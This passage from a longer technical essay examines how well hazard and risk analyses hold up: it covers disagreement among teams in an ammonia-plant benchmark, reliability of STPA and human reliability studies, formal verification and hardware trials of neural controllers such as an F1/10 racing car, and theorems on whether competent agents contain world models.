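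The seven teams did fairly well at identifying hazards. Some worked down from an accident to its causes, others worked up from deviations in pressure or flow, and others used checklists. The scenarios they chose differed a lot in detail, but every team found the most important hazardous events. This is encouraging for hazard analysis, but the teams themselves supplied the list of important events, so nobody would have noticed an event that all seven missed. The project also didn't analyze human and managerial factors in detail, and the teams might have disagreed more about those.

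The teams' frequency estimates, however, differed. The table gives the lowest and highest estimates for five events, the ratio between them, and the ratio after the teams recalculated with agreed assumptions.

| Event | Lowest and highest estimate, per year | Ratio | Ratio with common assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 1 in 50 million to 1 in 2,500 | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe on a tank's distribution line | 1 in 29 million to 1 in 4,300 | 6,800 | 44 |
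| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1 in 240,000 to 1 in 170 | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1 in 6.7 million to 1 in 270 | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank | 1 in 670 million to 1 in 4.3 million | 150 | 3,100 |

The 10-inch pipe shows how much of the disagreement was about the plant itself. One team had counted 10 metres of pipe and others 800 or 900. Some assumed the pipe was in use all year, and another assumed 20 hours a year. Once everyone assumed 10 metres and 8,000 hours, the ratio dropped from 20,000 to 6. The teams had been working from different system models, and a conversation with the plant's staff could have settled most of their differences. Lauridsen and colleagues blame the limited involvement of those staff and ambiguous wording in the scenarios.

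Such a conversation would not have settled the disagreement over the truck's unloading arm. One team had split the event into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Published failure data existed only for the first, so the team guessed the other three, and the guesses made up most of the total. Without that team's estimate, the ratio would be 40. Lauridsen and colleagues correctly call the estimate exceptionally pessimistic compared with the others, but that doesn't show the others were more accurate. Trucks do sometimes drive off while still connected, so a team that leaves this out of its model avoids having to guess a number but omits a real cause.

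Lauridsen and colleagues say that the common assumptions reduced the spread in estimates to a factor of roughly 10 to 100, except for the truck's unloading arm. But their results table shows that the estimates for the ship's arm still differ by a factor of about 620, and that those for the truck's tank moved further apart because one team's figure rose more than 600-fold.

A spread like this puts a floor under the error. Let a be the lowest estimate, b the highest and f the true frequency. Then

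(b / f) × (f / a) = b / a

so at least one of the two factors on the left must be as large as the square root of b / a. For the truck's arm, the square root of 14,000 is about 118, and at least one team was therefore wrong by a factor of 118 or more. The argument does not run the other way. A ratio of 6 for the pipe is compatible with every team being wrong by a factor of a thousand in the same direction, which could easily happen if they relied on the same failure data. Benchmark exercises can show that a model is bad, but agreement between teams is much weaker evidence that one is good.

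The teams agreed better on how to rank events by likelihood, as long as they used probabilities. All six teams that did so placed the catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely events, and four of them placed the failure of the ship's unloading arm among the most likely. The seventh team instead counted how many independent faults would have to coincide. This method reversed the ranking of these two events for the same plant, putting the truck's tank among the most likely and the ship's arm among the least likely.

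Some differences arose because the teams interpreted the same term differently. For the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that the whole contents entered the air at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held the liquid, and one assumed that 40 percent of the roof broke. Other differences arose because the physics was uncertain. If a ship's tank spilled ammonia onto water, the teams' estimates of the share that would evaporate ranged from 8 to 60 percent. Their estimates of how far the cloud could travel and still kill 1 percent of the people exposed ranged from 185 to 3,100 metres.

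Analysts can state their uncertainty, but they seem to underestimate it. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise on system reliability in which the teams' stated error ranges were much narrower than the differences between their best estimates. A team can calculate the effect of a failure rate twice as high as it assumed, but it is less likely to calculate the effect of a wrongly drawn plant boundary, because it believes the boundary is right.

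### Risk figures and the accidents that never come

Rae and colleagues reviewed exercises like ASSURANCE and found that results commonly differed by more than three orders of magnitude, and sometimes by six. They therefore reject the claim that quantitative risk analysis is accurate enough to compare with a safety target. A method must be precise to be accurate, and it is not precise if different people get very different answers when they apply it to the same system.

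The precision a decision needs depends on the margin between the estimate and the target. Rae and colleagues describe an American assessment of five nuclear reactors against a target of 5 in a million per year for the death of an individual soon after an accident. The estimate for two of the reactors was 0.5 in a million, so it had to be right to within a factor of ten to support the conclusion that they met the target. The ammonia teams would have had difficulty achieving that precision for a truck's hose.

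Operating experience does little to help check estimates of how often very rare events happen. Suppose analysts calculate that a plant will have a major accident once in a million years on average. If they are right, the chance of 40 years without one is 99.996 percent. If the true rate is once in a thousand years, the chance is still 96 percent, so 40 years without an accident is barely evidence for one rate over the other. It would be much stronger evidence against a rate of once in ten years, which would give less than a 2 percent chance of such a record.

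Even so, Rae and colleagues do not recommend that engineers stop using quantitative risk analysis. They think that, done well, it probably helps people design safer systems, because estimating numbers forces them to compare scenarios and notice where they know little. But they found no controlled evidence that it does this better than cheaper methods without numbers. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, likewise note that there is much less research on whether such analyses are valid than their wide use warrants.

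Researchers have also tried to calculate how confident people should be in a safety argument. In *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, Pasman and Rogers recount how Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 proposed techniques. Most combined experts' degrees of belief using Bayesian networks or related mathematics. For each of the 12, Graydon and Holloway constructed an example in which the calculated confidence was implausible. The techniques may still be useful, but a manufacturer could not settle doubts about its system model with one of them.

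The spread in the table does not refute a completeness claim, because such a claim contains no frequencies. A team could list every event and still estimate all the frequencies badly. But several of the disagreements about numbers began as disagreements about what was in the system, such as whether a truck can move while connected or whether the concrete wall holds. Anyone doing an STPA of the same plant would have to answer those questions too. Pasman and Rogers count identifying hazards and defining scenarios among the most serious problems in risk assessment, and say that analysts cannot be sure their scenarios are complete.

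### Whether different analysts find the same hazards

Researchers can compare hazard analysis methods by counting what people find with them. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) had 21 students apply STPA, fault trees, and failure mode and effects analysis to a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students found more of the software safety requirements with STPA, though it took longer for people with little experience. This comparison helps engineers choose a method, but it doesn't measure how many requirements the students missed, so even the longer lists could be far from complete.

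Researchers need a reference list of risks to measure how many an analyst misses. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) used signal detection theory to test STPA and two other systems-based methods. A risk on both the analyst's list and the reference list counted as a hit, one only on the reference list as a miss, and one only on the analyst's list as a false alarm. They also tested whether the same people got the same results when they repeated the analysis. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate validity and repeatability, with no statistically significant differences between them.

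A computer can check STPA's third step for completeness, but only after somebody has chosen the controllers, the variables and the losses. A different person, or the same person a few weeks later, may choose differently, which probably explains much of the inconsistency between analyses.

In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon studied one of the other methods that Hulme and colleagues tested. Individual participants did poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled their analyses. This may be because analysts miss different hazards. If each independently finds 40 percent of the hazards, five together find 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 percent. But if a hazard depends on which side of the train the platform is on, and all five analysts receive the same diagram with no variable for the platform side, each has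 almost no chance of finding that hazard, and a sixth analyst would not help. Pooling therefore makes up for careless searching within a model, but the analysts would have to draw their own diagrams before comparing notes, as the ammonia teams did, to make up for a bad model.

Dallat and Salmon also asked experts to review the false alarms, which participants had been marked down for because the reference list lacked them, and concluded that some may be credible risks. This is a problem for scoring against a reference list, because the list itself comes from a hazard analysis and may omit hazards for the same reasons that other analyses do.

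*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing the causes that analysts identified with the hazardous events reported over a system's lifetime. Because these events do not depend on the analysts' assumptions, the comparison can reveal gaps that no expert had thought of. However, it needs a long record and can only reveal gaps that have already led to hazardous events. It also works best for systems that stay the same, and a manufacturer may retrain a learned controller several times before a long enough record exists.

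### People as controllers

Engineers have long certified systems in which some controllers are people, whose process models nobody can read. In human reliability analysis, specialists predict how likely an operator is to make a particular mistake, given factors such as the time available, the displays and the operator's training.

The best-known test of these predictions is the International HRA Empirical Study, which used the control-room simulator of the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. About a dozen teams of analysts predicted how nuclear operators would handle two emergencies, a ruptured tube in a steam generator and a loss of feedwater, each in an easier and a harder version. Fourteen crews of licensed operators then dealt with the ruptured tube in the simulator. In the easier version they had the usual clue, a radiation reading from the steam side of the plant, but in the harder version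 a steam line broke first and the clue was missing. One crew failed to isolate the damaged generator in time in the easier version, and seven failed in the harder one.

In STPA's terms, the harder version removed feedback that the crews used to update their process models. An analyst could have seen this danger from a control structure without knowing any psychology. Estimating how often it would cause a crew to fail was much harder, and the teams' estimates for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more. The crews also behaved differently from one another, despite having similar training and the same procedures.

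Fourteen crews is a large sample for a nuclear simulator study, but it allows only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Even if all fourteen had succeeded, the true failure rate could have been as high as 19 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The sample is still useful because crews have so much in common. They have the same kind of memory and attention, tire in similar ways, and have passed similar exams, so what fourteen crews do when a radiation reading is missing is evidence of what a fifteenth would do. Engineers can still misjudge how people will respond, as Boeing did with pilots on the 737 MAX, but they have decades of records to correct their assumptions.

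The manufacturer can copy a trained brake controller exactly, so a test of one copy applies to every copy, and the copies don't differ in fatigue as human operators do. But engineers may learn little from that test about a different network, even one with the same job. Psychologists can apply what they learn from one operator to another, and much of human reliability analysis relies on such knowledge, but engineers cannot yet transfer knowledge between networks in the same way.

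Because a network can be copied, engineers can run experiments on it that they could not run on a crew. Operators who have seen an emergency once will remember it the second time. An engineer can return a network to the same state, change one wheel-speed reading to zero, and see whether it releases the brakes. This would answer the question that the STPA Handbook raises about a brake unit that wrongly registers that the aircraft has stopped, at least for the conditions in that run. Such runs cost far less than a crew's day in a simulator, but their results are only as accurate as the simulated surroundings.

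It is less clear whether being able to inspect a network's internals makes up for being unable to interview it. An operator's account may be mistaken or dishonest, which investigators know to check for, but it is already in words that an analyst can put into a diagram. Before an analyst can do the same with a network, somebody has to work out what its numbers represent.

The hazard list may also depend on who or what is in control. Analysts choose their variables partly from experience of how people go wrong. They include the signal because a driver may misread it, and they leave out the colour of the platform, which is sensible for a human driver. But a network that learned to recognise stations from camera images could rely on that colour, and a repainted station would then be a context that mattered. A list of variables that was good enough for a driver can therefore become incomplete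 when a network takes over, even though the train and track haven't changed.

A controller is less useful for catching another's mistakes when the two are exact copies. Suppose two pilots each have a 1 percent chance of misreading an instrument. If their mistakes are independent, both will misread it about once in 10,000 times. Real pilots both misread it more often than that, because a confusing display confuses both of them. But two copies of a network that receive the same input from the same starting state will normally make the same mistake, so the second will rarely catch it. Similarly, a sensor reading that misleads one human driver in a hundred will cause scattered incidents, which engineers can learn from, while one that misleads a network will do so in every vehicle in the fleet that receives it.

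An operator's record also remains useful evidence through a good deal of change. A pilot's twenty years of flying still count after a refresher course, because the course is unlikely to have changed how the pilot lands. But after a manufacturer retrains a brake network, the old test results are for a controller that is no longer on the aircraft.

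## Hardware trials of formally verified neural controllers

A manufacturer that retrains a controller can no longer rely on its earlier tests, but it could try to prove the new network safe before anyone uses it. This takes closed-loop verification, which analyzes the network together with a model of the physical system as the network steers, the car moves, the sensors return new readings, and the network steers again. Because the proof covers only the model, someone still has to build and drive a real car to learn whether the result holds for it.

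Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, gave an early closed-loop proof for a neural network that steers a simulated car along a straight path. They searched for a barrier certificate, a function that is zero or less at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and decreasing wherever it equals zero. If such a function exists, the car never reaches an unsafe state, however long it drives. The method worked for networks with a thousand neurons, but the only inputs were the car's exact distance from the path and its exact angle to it. Tuncali and colleagues also assumed that the deployed system would have the same dynamics as the one in the proof.

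### A racing car in a hallway

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, made the problem harder by giving the network raw readings from a laser scanner. They then tested the network on the real car, a one-tenth-scale F1/10 racing car that had to drive along a hallway 1.5 metres wide and make a 90-degree right turn.

Their model of the car has four variables: two for position, one for speed and one for heading. The throttle is constant, so the network controls only the steering. With the values the team measured, the speed v and heading θ change as follows, where δ is the steering angle:

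dv/dt = −1.633 v + 1.633 × 0.2 × (16 − 4)

dθ/dt = v tan δ / 0.45

The car's speed levels off at 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 m/s. At the largest steering angle, 15 degrees, the car turns with a radius of about 1.7 metres. This radius is greater than the width of the hallway, so the car has to begin its turn at roughly the right moment, and it travels 24 centimetres between steering commands. The model ignores the small angle between where the car points and where it goes, because most verification tools could not handle the arctangent in the formula. Ivanov and colleagues found that omitting this angle made no significant difference at such low speeds.

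The scanner model calculates each reading geometrically, as the perpendicular distance to the first wall the ray meets divided by the cosine of the ray's angle from the perpendicular, up to a limit of 5 metres. Some readings are very sensitive to the car's heading. If the car is 0.75 metres from a side wall, a ray that meets the wall at 10 degrees reads 4.32 metres, and turning the car by one degree can shorten this to 3.93 metres. The same turn changes the reading of a ray pointing straight at the wall by about a tenth of a millimetre.

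The team trained the networks by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out commands in a simulator and software adjusts it to earn more reward. A network earned 10 points for every step without a crash and lost 100 for a crash. Outside the turns, it also lost points for steering sharply, partly because smooth steering is easier to verify. The team trained six networks with the DDPG algorithm and six with TD3, a later version that makes training more stable by estimating future reward with two extra networks instead of one. All twelve networks used 21 of the scanner's 1,081 rays.

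### What the tool proved

The property was that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway stays at least 0.3 metres from every wall for 7 seconds. In that time the car rounds the turn and gets about halfway down the next hallway.

Ivanov and colleagues used their own tool, Verisig, which rewrites the network as a hybrid system, one that combines continuous change with jumps between modes. Another tool, Flow*, can then analyze the network, the car and the scanner as a single system. Flow* computes how a whole set of possible states changes over time, rather than simulating one car at a time. It represents each set by a polynomial and an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. If none of these sets touches the forbidden strip along the walls, no car that obeys the model does either. The sets are always somewhat too large, so a failed proof does not mean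 that the network is unsafe.

To keep the sets small, the team divided the starting range into pieces half a centimetre wide, or narrower if the proof failed. Near the turn, a scanner ray could hit either of two walls depending on where in the set the car was, and the tool had to follow each case separately. Verifying one piece took between one and two and a half hours on average. Only about a tenth of that time was spent on the network, and most of the rest on the car and the scanner.

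Verisig proved the property for seven of the twelve networks. It ran out of time on four and crashed on one. For another network with 41 rays, it finished 98 of 100 pieces, and it finished none of the networks with 61 rays.

### The trials

The team then ran each of the twelve networks ten times in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the model, and ten more times after covering most of the hallway's reflective surfaces. Adding up their results by group gives the following numbers of safe runs.

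| Networks | Reflective surfaces covered | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 109 of 120 (91%) | 76 of 120 (63%) |
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| Five unverified | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| DDPG, two verified | 18 of 20 (90%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| DDPG, four unverified | 36 of 40 (90%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| TD3, five verified | 46 of 50 (92%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
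| TD3, one unverified | 9 of 10 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |

Ivanov and colleagues describe verification as strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the surfaces were covered, but unverified networks behaved just as safely in those trials. The trials do support the model, because networks trained on its description of the scanner mostly avoided the walls when the scanner worked roughly as described.

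In the uncovered hallway, the verified networks had a slightly higher success rate than the unverified ones (67 percent against 58), but the difference comes from the training algorithm. Five of the seven verified networks were trained with TD3, and TD3 networks did well whether or not Verisig had verified them. The two verified DDPG networks did worse than the unverified DDPG networks, with one crashing in all ten runs and the other in eight.

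Ten runs are too few to estimate any one network's crash rate precisely. Nine safe runs out of ten are compatible with a true crash rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The comparison between verified and unverified networks is even weaker evidence, because there were only seven networks in one group and five in the other. But chance does not plausibly explain the fall from 18 safe runs to 2, and a single crash would have been enough to show that the proof did not cover the real hallway.

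The trials also used a weaker safety criterion than the proof. Ivanov and colleagues counted a run as safe unless the car hit a wall, so a car that passed 10 centimetres from the wall violated the proved property but still counted as safe. The number of runs that satisfied the property may therefore be lower than the number of safe runs in the table.

Difficulty in verifying a network may have been a sign that it would crash in the trials. The five networks that Verisig could handle in half-centimetre pieces each had nine safe runs in the uncovered hallway, while the two that needed narrower pieces kept crashing. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network needing narrower pieces may be more sensitive to its inputs. This is plausible, but the first five were all TD3 networks and the other two were DDPG networks, so the trials cannot separate the effect of sensitivity from that of the training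 algorithm. The TD3 network that made Verisig itself crash also had nine safe runs, which slightly favours the training algorithm as the explanation.

### A known network and a wrong sensor model

When a ray strikes a shiny surface at an angle, it can bounce away without returning to the scanner, which then registers nothing in that direction. In the model, every ray returns from the first wall it meets, so no state of the modelled car produces a scan with a gap in the wall. One such scan from the real car is enough to break reachset conformance.

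An error in the control loop's sensor box, which the engineers had filled in themselves, caused the failure. The two boxes that training leaves blank caused no trouble here. Ivanov and colleagues had every weight of every network, and their proof took all of them into account without needing to know what any number inside the network stood for, but full knowledge of a controller does not validate the environment model.

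The outcome still depended on the network. All twelve networks used the same faulty scanner, but some drove round the corner nine times out of ten while others hit the wall every time. An analyst at the fourth step of STPA could have identified reflections by asking how the distance readings might be wrong, without looking at a network. But the control structure would not have shown which networks would tolerate reflections.

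A fault is easy to test in simulation once somebody has thought of it. Ivanov and colleagues returned to the simulator and removed five LiDAR rays at random around the turn. Of the four networks they tested, the two that had done badly in the real hallway were safe in 24 and 51 percent of simulated runs, and two TD3 networks were safe in 75 and 83 percent. The team could therefore reproduce the failures, but could not train a network that reliably coped with missing rays. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) has since used missing rays as a test case, in simulations that reuse a controller from the 2019 study with three or five rays removed.

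### Learning the scanner's faults from data

Four years later, a team that included two of the original researchers tried to repair the environment model. In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) kept the geometric scanner model and added a network trained on 115 recorded runs from the hallway. The network takes the car's position and the ideal scan and predicts which rays will fail to return, and the model sets those rays to the maximum range. Waite and colleagues chose a yes-or-no prediction because a ray either returns or does not, and a network with a smooth output would also produce in-between readings that never occur.

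The recordings contained scans but no positions, so the team used the 2019 models of the car and the scanner to estimate where the car had been. Any errors in those models could carry over into the new one. The team trained on all 115 runs and kept none for testing. The largest version of the noise model labelled every ray correctly in 100 percent of the scans, but it had been trained on those scans.

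Waite and colleagues compared how often each of the twelve controllers crashed in the real hallway and in simulation with the new noise, instead of using a test set. Most of the results were fairly close. One TD3 network, for instance, was safe in 90 percent of real runs and 92 percent of simulated ones. But one DDPG network was safe in only 4 of 10 real runs, compared with 84 to 89 percent of simulated ones, depending on the size of the noise model. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the noise model was probably still missing something that affected this network.

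For the proof, the team trained a small network to turn faulty scans back into clean ones and put it in front of one TD3 controller. They then verified that the car gets safely round the turn with the learned noise model in the loop. That model matched the recording on every ray in 87 percent of the training scans.

Verisig had to divide the same 20-centimetre starting range into 8,236 pieces, which took three hours each on average. Verifying a single turn therefore took about 2.8 years of computing time, spread over many processors, compared with about 90 hours for the 2019 proof of the same controller without noise. The new proof also stops where the recordings stop, partway along the second hallway, because the noise model is not reliable beyond that point. Waite and colleagues left a trial on the real car for future work, so nobody had yet shown that the repaired model predicted anything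 new. They also describe all twelve of the 2019 controllers as verified, although the original results include proofs for only seven.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) bounds the errors in the racing car's estimated position and heading instead of modelling the scanner's faults ray by ray. In this version of the car, a network and a filter estimate how far the car is from its intended path and how far its heading is off. A short hand-written rule then steers fully left or fully right. The team measured the errors on a set of runs and derived limits that should hold throughout a new run with 95 percent probability. The errors were largest near the corner, so the team fitted separate limits for different parts of the hallway. They then used Verisig to show that a car whose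 errors stay within these limits keeps about 20 centimetres from the walls for 50 steps, or 5 seconds.

This design fills in the blank boxes because the network's output has a stated meaning in the analysts' own variables and the control algorithm is one line of arithmetic. But the 95 percent figure applies only to new runs that resemble the recorded ones, as with the car brake. Geng and colleagues did not test the result on hardware, and most of their proofs took around 210 hours.

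Another option is to model a network's errors separately for different conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, a 2025 study, does this for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. The researchers sorted Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and modelled the errors for each group. This makes the model more accurate, but only for the conditions that the researchers thought to separate.

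### When the intended behaviour is written down

Engineers can check a network more thoroughly if they already know what it should do in each situation. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, takes its advice on turning from a large table that its designers computed in advance. In 2016 Kyle Julian and colleagues proposed compressing the table by training networks to reproduce it. For any arrangement of two aircraft in the table, an engineer can compare the network's advice with the table's. Nobody could do this for the racing car, because its designers had specified a reward but no correct steering angle for each scan.

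Comparing the network with the table it copies is verification, not validation. The table came from a model of how aircraft move, so a network that copied it perfectly would also copy any mistakes in that model. An imperfect copy can add its own mistakes. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the networks of an early ACAS Xu prototype in a closed loop and found them unsafe.

### Recent trials on robots

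More recent studies combine some form of verification with hardware trials, usually on slow robots or laboratory equipment. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) trained networks to balance a pole on a moving cart and to fly a four-rotor drone. They tested each network on random scenarios in a simulator until they had 99 percent confidence that it would break a safety limit in at most 1 percent of such scenarios. They then widened the range of starting states, trained the network further and tested it again. The final networks worked on the real cart and the real drone, even with a strong fan blowing at them.

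Earlier versions of the same networks had passed the same kind of test over a smaller range of starting states, but some of them later failed. One could not keep the pole balanced, and two versions for the drone failed in a more detailed simulator before anyone tried them on the real machine. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified range is essential for moving to hardware. But the final networks had also trained for longer, which may have mattered as much as the larger range, and the study covers only two machines.

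The study also included a conventional controller, with no neural network, whose mathematical safety certificate was based on a simplified linear model. The controller failed on the real drone with the fan running. Curcio and colleagues attribute the failure to the mismatch between the model and the drone, the same kind of problem the racing car had.

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, ran 500 trials on a wheeled robot, far more than the other studies here. Their method calculates the full range of commands the network could give if its sensor readings were slightly off. It then checks whether any of nine commands from that range would cause a collision before the next command. The safety rate is the share of visited states that pass. He and colleagues state that the formal guarantee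 covers the range of commands, not the robot's path.

| | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a collision | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| States that pass the check | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The safety rate held steady in the real world even though collisions became nearly five times as common, so it is a poor guide to whether the robot will crash. He and colleagues nonetheless take the steady rate as a sign that the network kept its safety margins there. One reason for the mismatch is that the rate averages over every moment of every run, and even in the real runs that ended in a collision, 91 percent of the states passed. Another is that the check allows for small errors in the readings, while He and colleagues attribute the poorer real-world results partly to delays in the robot's response. They also trained the network on a simulated TurtleBot3 but ran it on a different robot, a Clearpath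 Jackal. The simulated collision rate varied a lot between training runs, so the size of the increase in collisions is uncertain. *ROVER* (2025), a TurtleBot3 study, found a milder gap, with the real robot reaching its goal but turning more often than in simulation.

Robots increasingly use foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, which are far too big for tools like Verisig. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) split the controller in two to avoid this problem. The large model processes images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers to a small network, which also receives the distance readings and chooses the action. The researchers verify only the small network, for every list of numbers the large model could send. The result therefore holds however the large model interprets its surroundings, so analysts don't have to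 fill in its process model for this one purpose.

On a real indoor robot, the method certified 77 percent of the small network's possible inputs, with a small statistical allowance for error. For the remaining inputs, a run-time shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. The robot had no collisions in 18 episodes with the shield on, and collided in 27.8 percent of episodes with the shield off. It reached its goal in 61 percent of episodes either way. Zero collisions in 18 episodes is still consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 15 percent.

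Corsi and colleagues verify rules about sensor readings, for example that the robot must not drive forward when the measured distance ahead is very short. STPA's unsafe control actions refer instead to the true state of the world. Corsi and colleagues link the two by assuming that the safety sensors are properly calibrated. If a polished door deflected the laser, the sensor reading would indicate open space, and the shield would let the robot drive on because it relies on the same reading.

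## Experiments that look for a process model inside a trained network

An analyst at the fourth step of STPA needs to know what a network represents about its surroundings, which those trials did not require. Computer scientists usually call this internal representation a world model, though they use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) mentions uses that range from video generators and learned simulators to policies (rules for choosing actions) that contain a model only implicitly. A process model can include both the current state of the controlled process (the aircraft has landed) and its dynamics (braking will slow it down), and researchers use different experiments to look for each.

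### Whether a good controller must contain a model

If every competent controller had to contain an accurate model of its process, analysts could fill in the process-model box from performance alone. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed to prove something close to this. In their setting, a system's state and a regulator's response together determine an outcome. The best regulator is the one whose outcomes vary least, as measured by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same.

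Suppose that in one state of the system, the regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to B. Shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator is not optimal. In an optimal regulator, all the responses used in a given state lead to the same outcome, so a designer can delete all but one of them without changing the outcome. The remaining rule assigns one response to each state, and Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system.

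A thermostat that turns the heating on when it is cold outside and off when it is warm has a model in this sense. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that a regulator that gives the same response in every state also has one. The entropy measure also counts a railway as perfectly regulated if its trains crash on every journey. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, although they consider these unnecessarily complex. John Wentworth, quoted in the LessWrong post *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, thought their paper might have the most misleading title he had seen in mathematics.

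Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version that does cover every good regulator. They start from a set of combined states of the agent and its surroundings. Every state in the set is acceptable, and the system never leaves the set. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can list the states of the surroundings that occur with it in this set and treat that list as the agent's belief. These beliefs update consistently as new sensor readings arrive. A doorstop also meets these conditions, but it has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial.

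Even a nontrivial belief of this kind would be of little use for checking a system model. The observer derives the belief from a description of the surroundings, and Virgo and colleagues note that this description need not be true. If analysts left rain out of their environment model, the beliefs they attributed to the controller would also omit rain.

### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

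Richens and colleagues proved a more informative result under stronger assumptions. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that each action has a fixed probability P of leading from one given state to another. The agent observes the state fully, always acts the same way in the same circumstances, and takes goals as instructions. A goal can be a chain of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several chains. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest chain. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

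Under these assumptions, anyone who can give the agent instructions can estimate P from its choices, without inspecting the agent or observing any outcomes. Suppose an agent drives a test car that skids with probability 0.3 whenever it brakes on a certain wet patch. An experimenter tells it to brake there 20 times and achieve either "at most r skids" or "more than r skids", and the agent's first action commits it to one of them. A perfect agent picks "more than r" for every r up to 5, because even "more than 5" has a 58 percent chance. At r = 6 it switches, because "at most 6" has a 61 percent chance. The switch shows that the median number of skids is 6, so the probability of a skid is between about 0.28 and 0.33.

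A less competent agent may pick the worse option when the two are close. With δ = 0.4, the switch in this example could come at 5, 6 or 7, so the estimate is vaguer. In general, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 10% | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 10% | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 50% | 0.10 |
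| 0.5 | 101 | 90% | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 10% | 0.0047 |

Depth can make up for poor performance, so an agent that often fails at very long tasks may still reveal an accurate model. But in the last row, an error of up to 0.0047 around a true value of 0.001 means that the extracted model could put the probability at zero. To guarantee an error of at most half the true value, the agent would have to be competent at goals with about 8,900 subgoals. Richens and colleagues say that an imperfect agent need not learn rare transitions, and many of the transitions in a hazard analysis are rare.

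The theorem does not cover short-sighted agents. An agent whose goals all concern the next step only has to know which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is to succeed. An agent that brakes gently to avoid an immediate skid may do the same whether gentle braking works 40 or 90 percent of the time. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can extract even a rough value of P from such an agent's choices.

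The theorem doesn't apply to the racing-car networks either, because they had one built-in task and took no instructions, so nobody could offer them a choice of goals. The same would be true of a brake network. A household robot that follows spoken instructions is closer to what the theorem describes.

The assumptions may be stricter than necessary. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the proof guaranteed nothing about the accuracy of the extracted model, but the model's average error still fell as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the proof to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that cannot observe everything. The second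 extension matters for STPA because a brake unit cannot directly observe whether the aircraft has landed and must infer it from switches.

Even when the theorem applies, the model that Richens and colleagues extract describes the real dynamics of the agent's surroundings. They say explicitly that they are not trying to recover the agent's own view of those dynamics, which is what a process model describes. The two are close only because the theorem assumes that the agent is competent. The guarantee therefore does not hold in the cases an analyst is looking for, such as the Mars Polar Lander, where the controller performed terribly because its process model was wrong. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that recovers the agent's own model, but it assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. An analyst would need separate evidence for this, and would also have to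 assume that the agent makes the same choices when queried as it would in use.

The person asking the questions also has to supply the list of states, so the extracted model leaves out whatever that person leaves out.

### Good routes from a bad map

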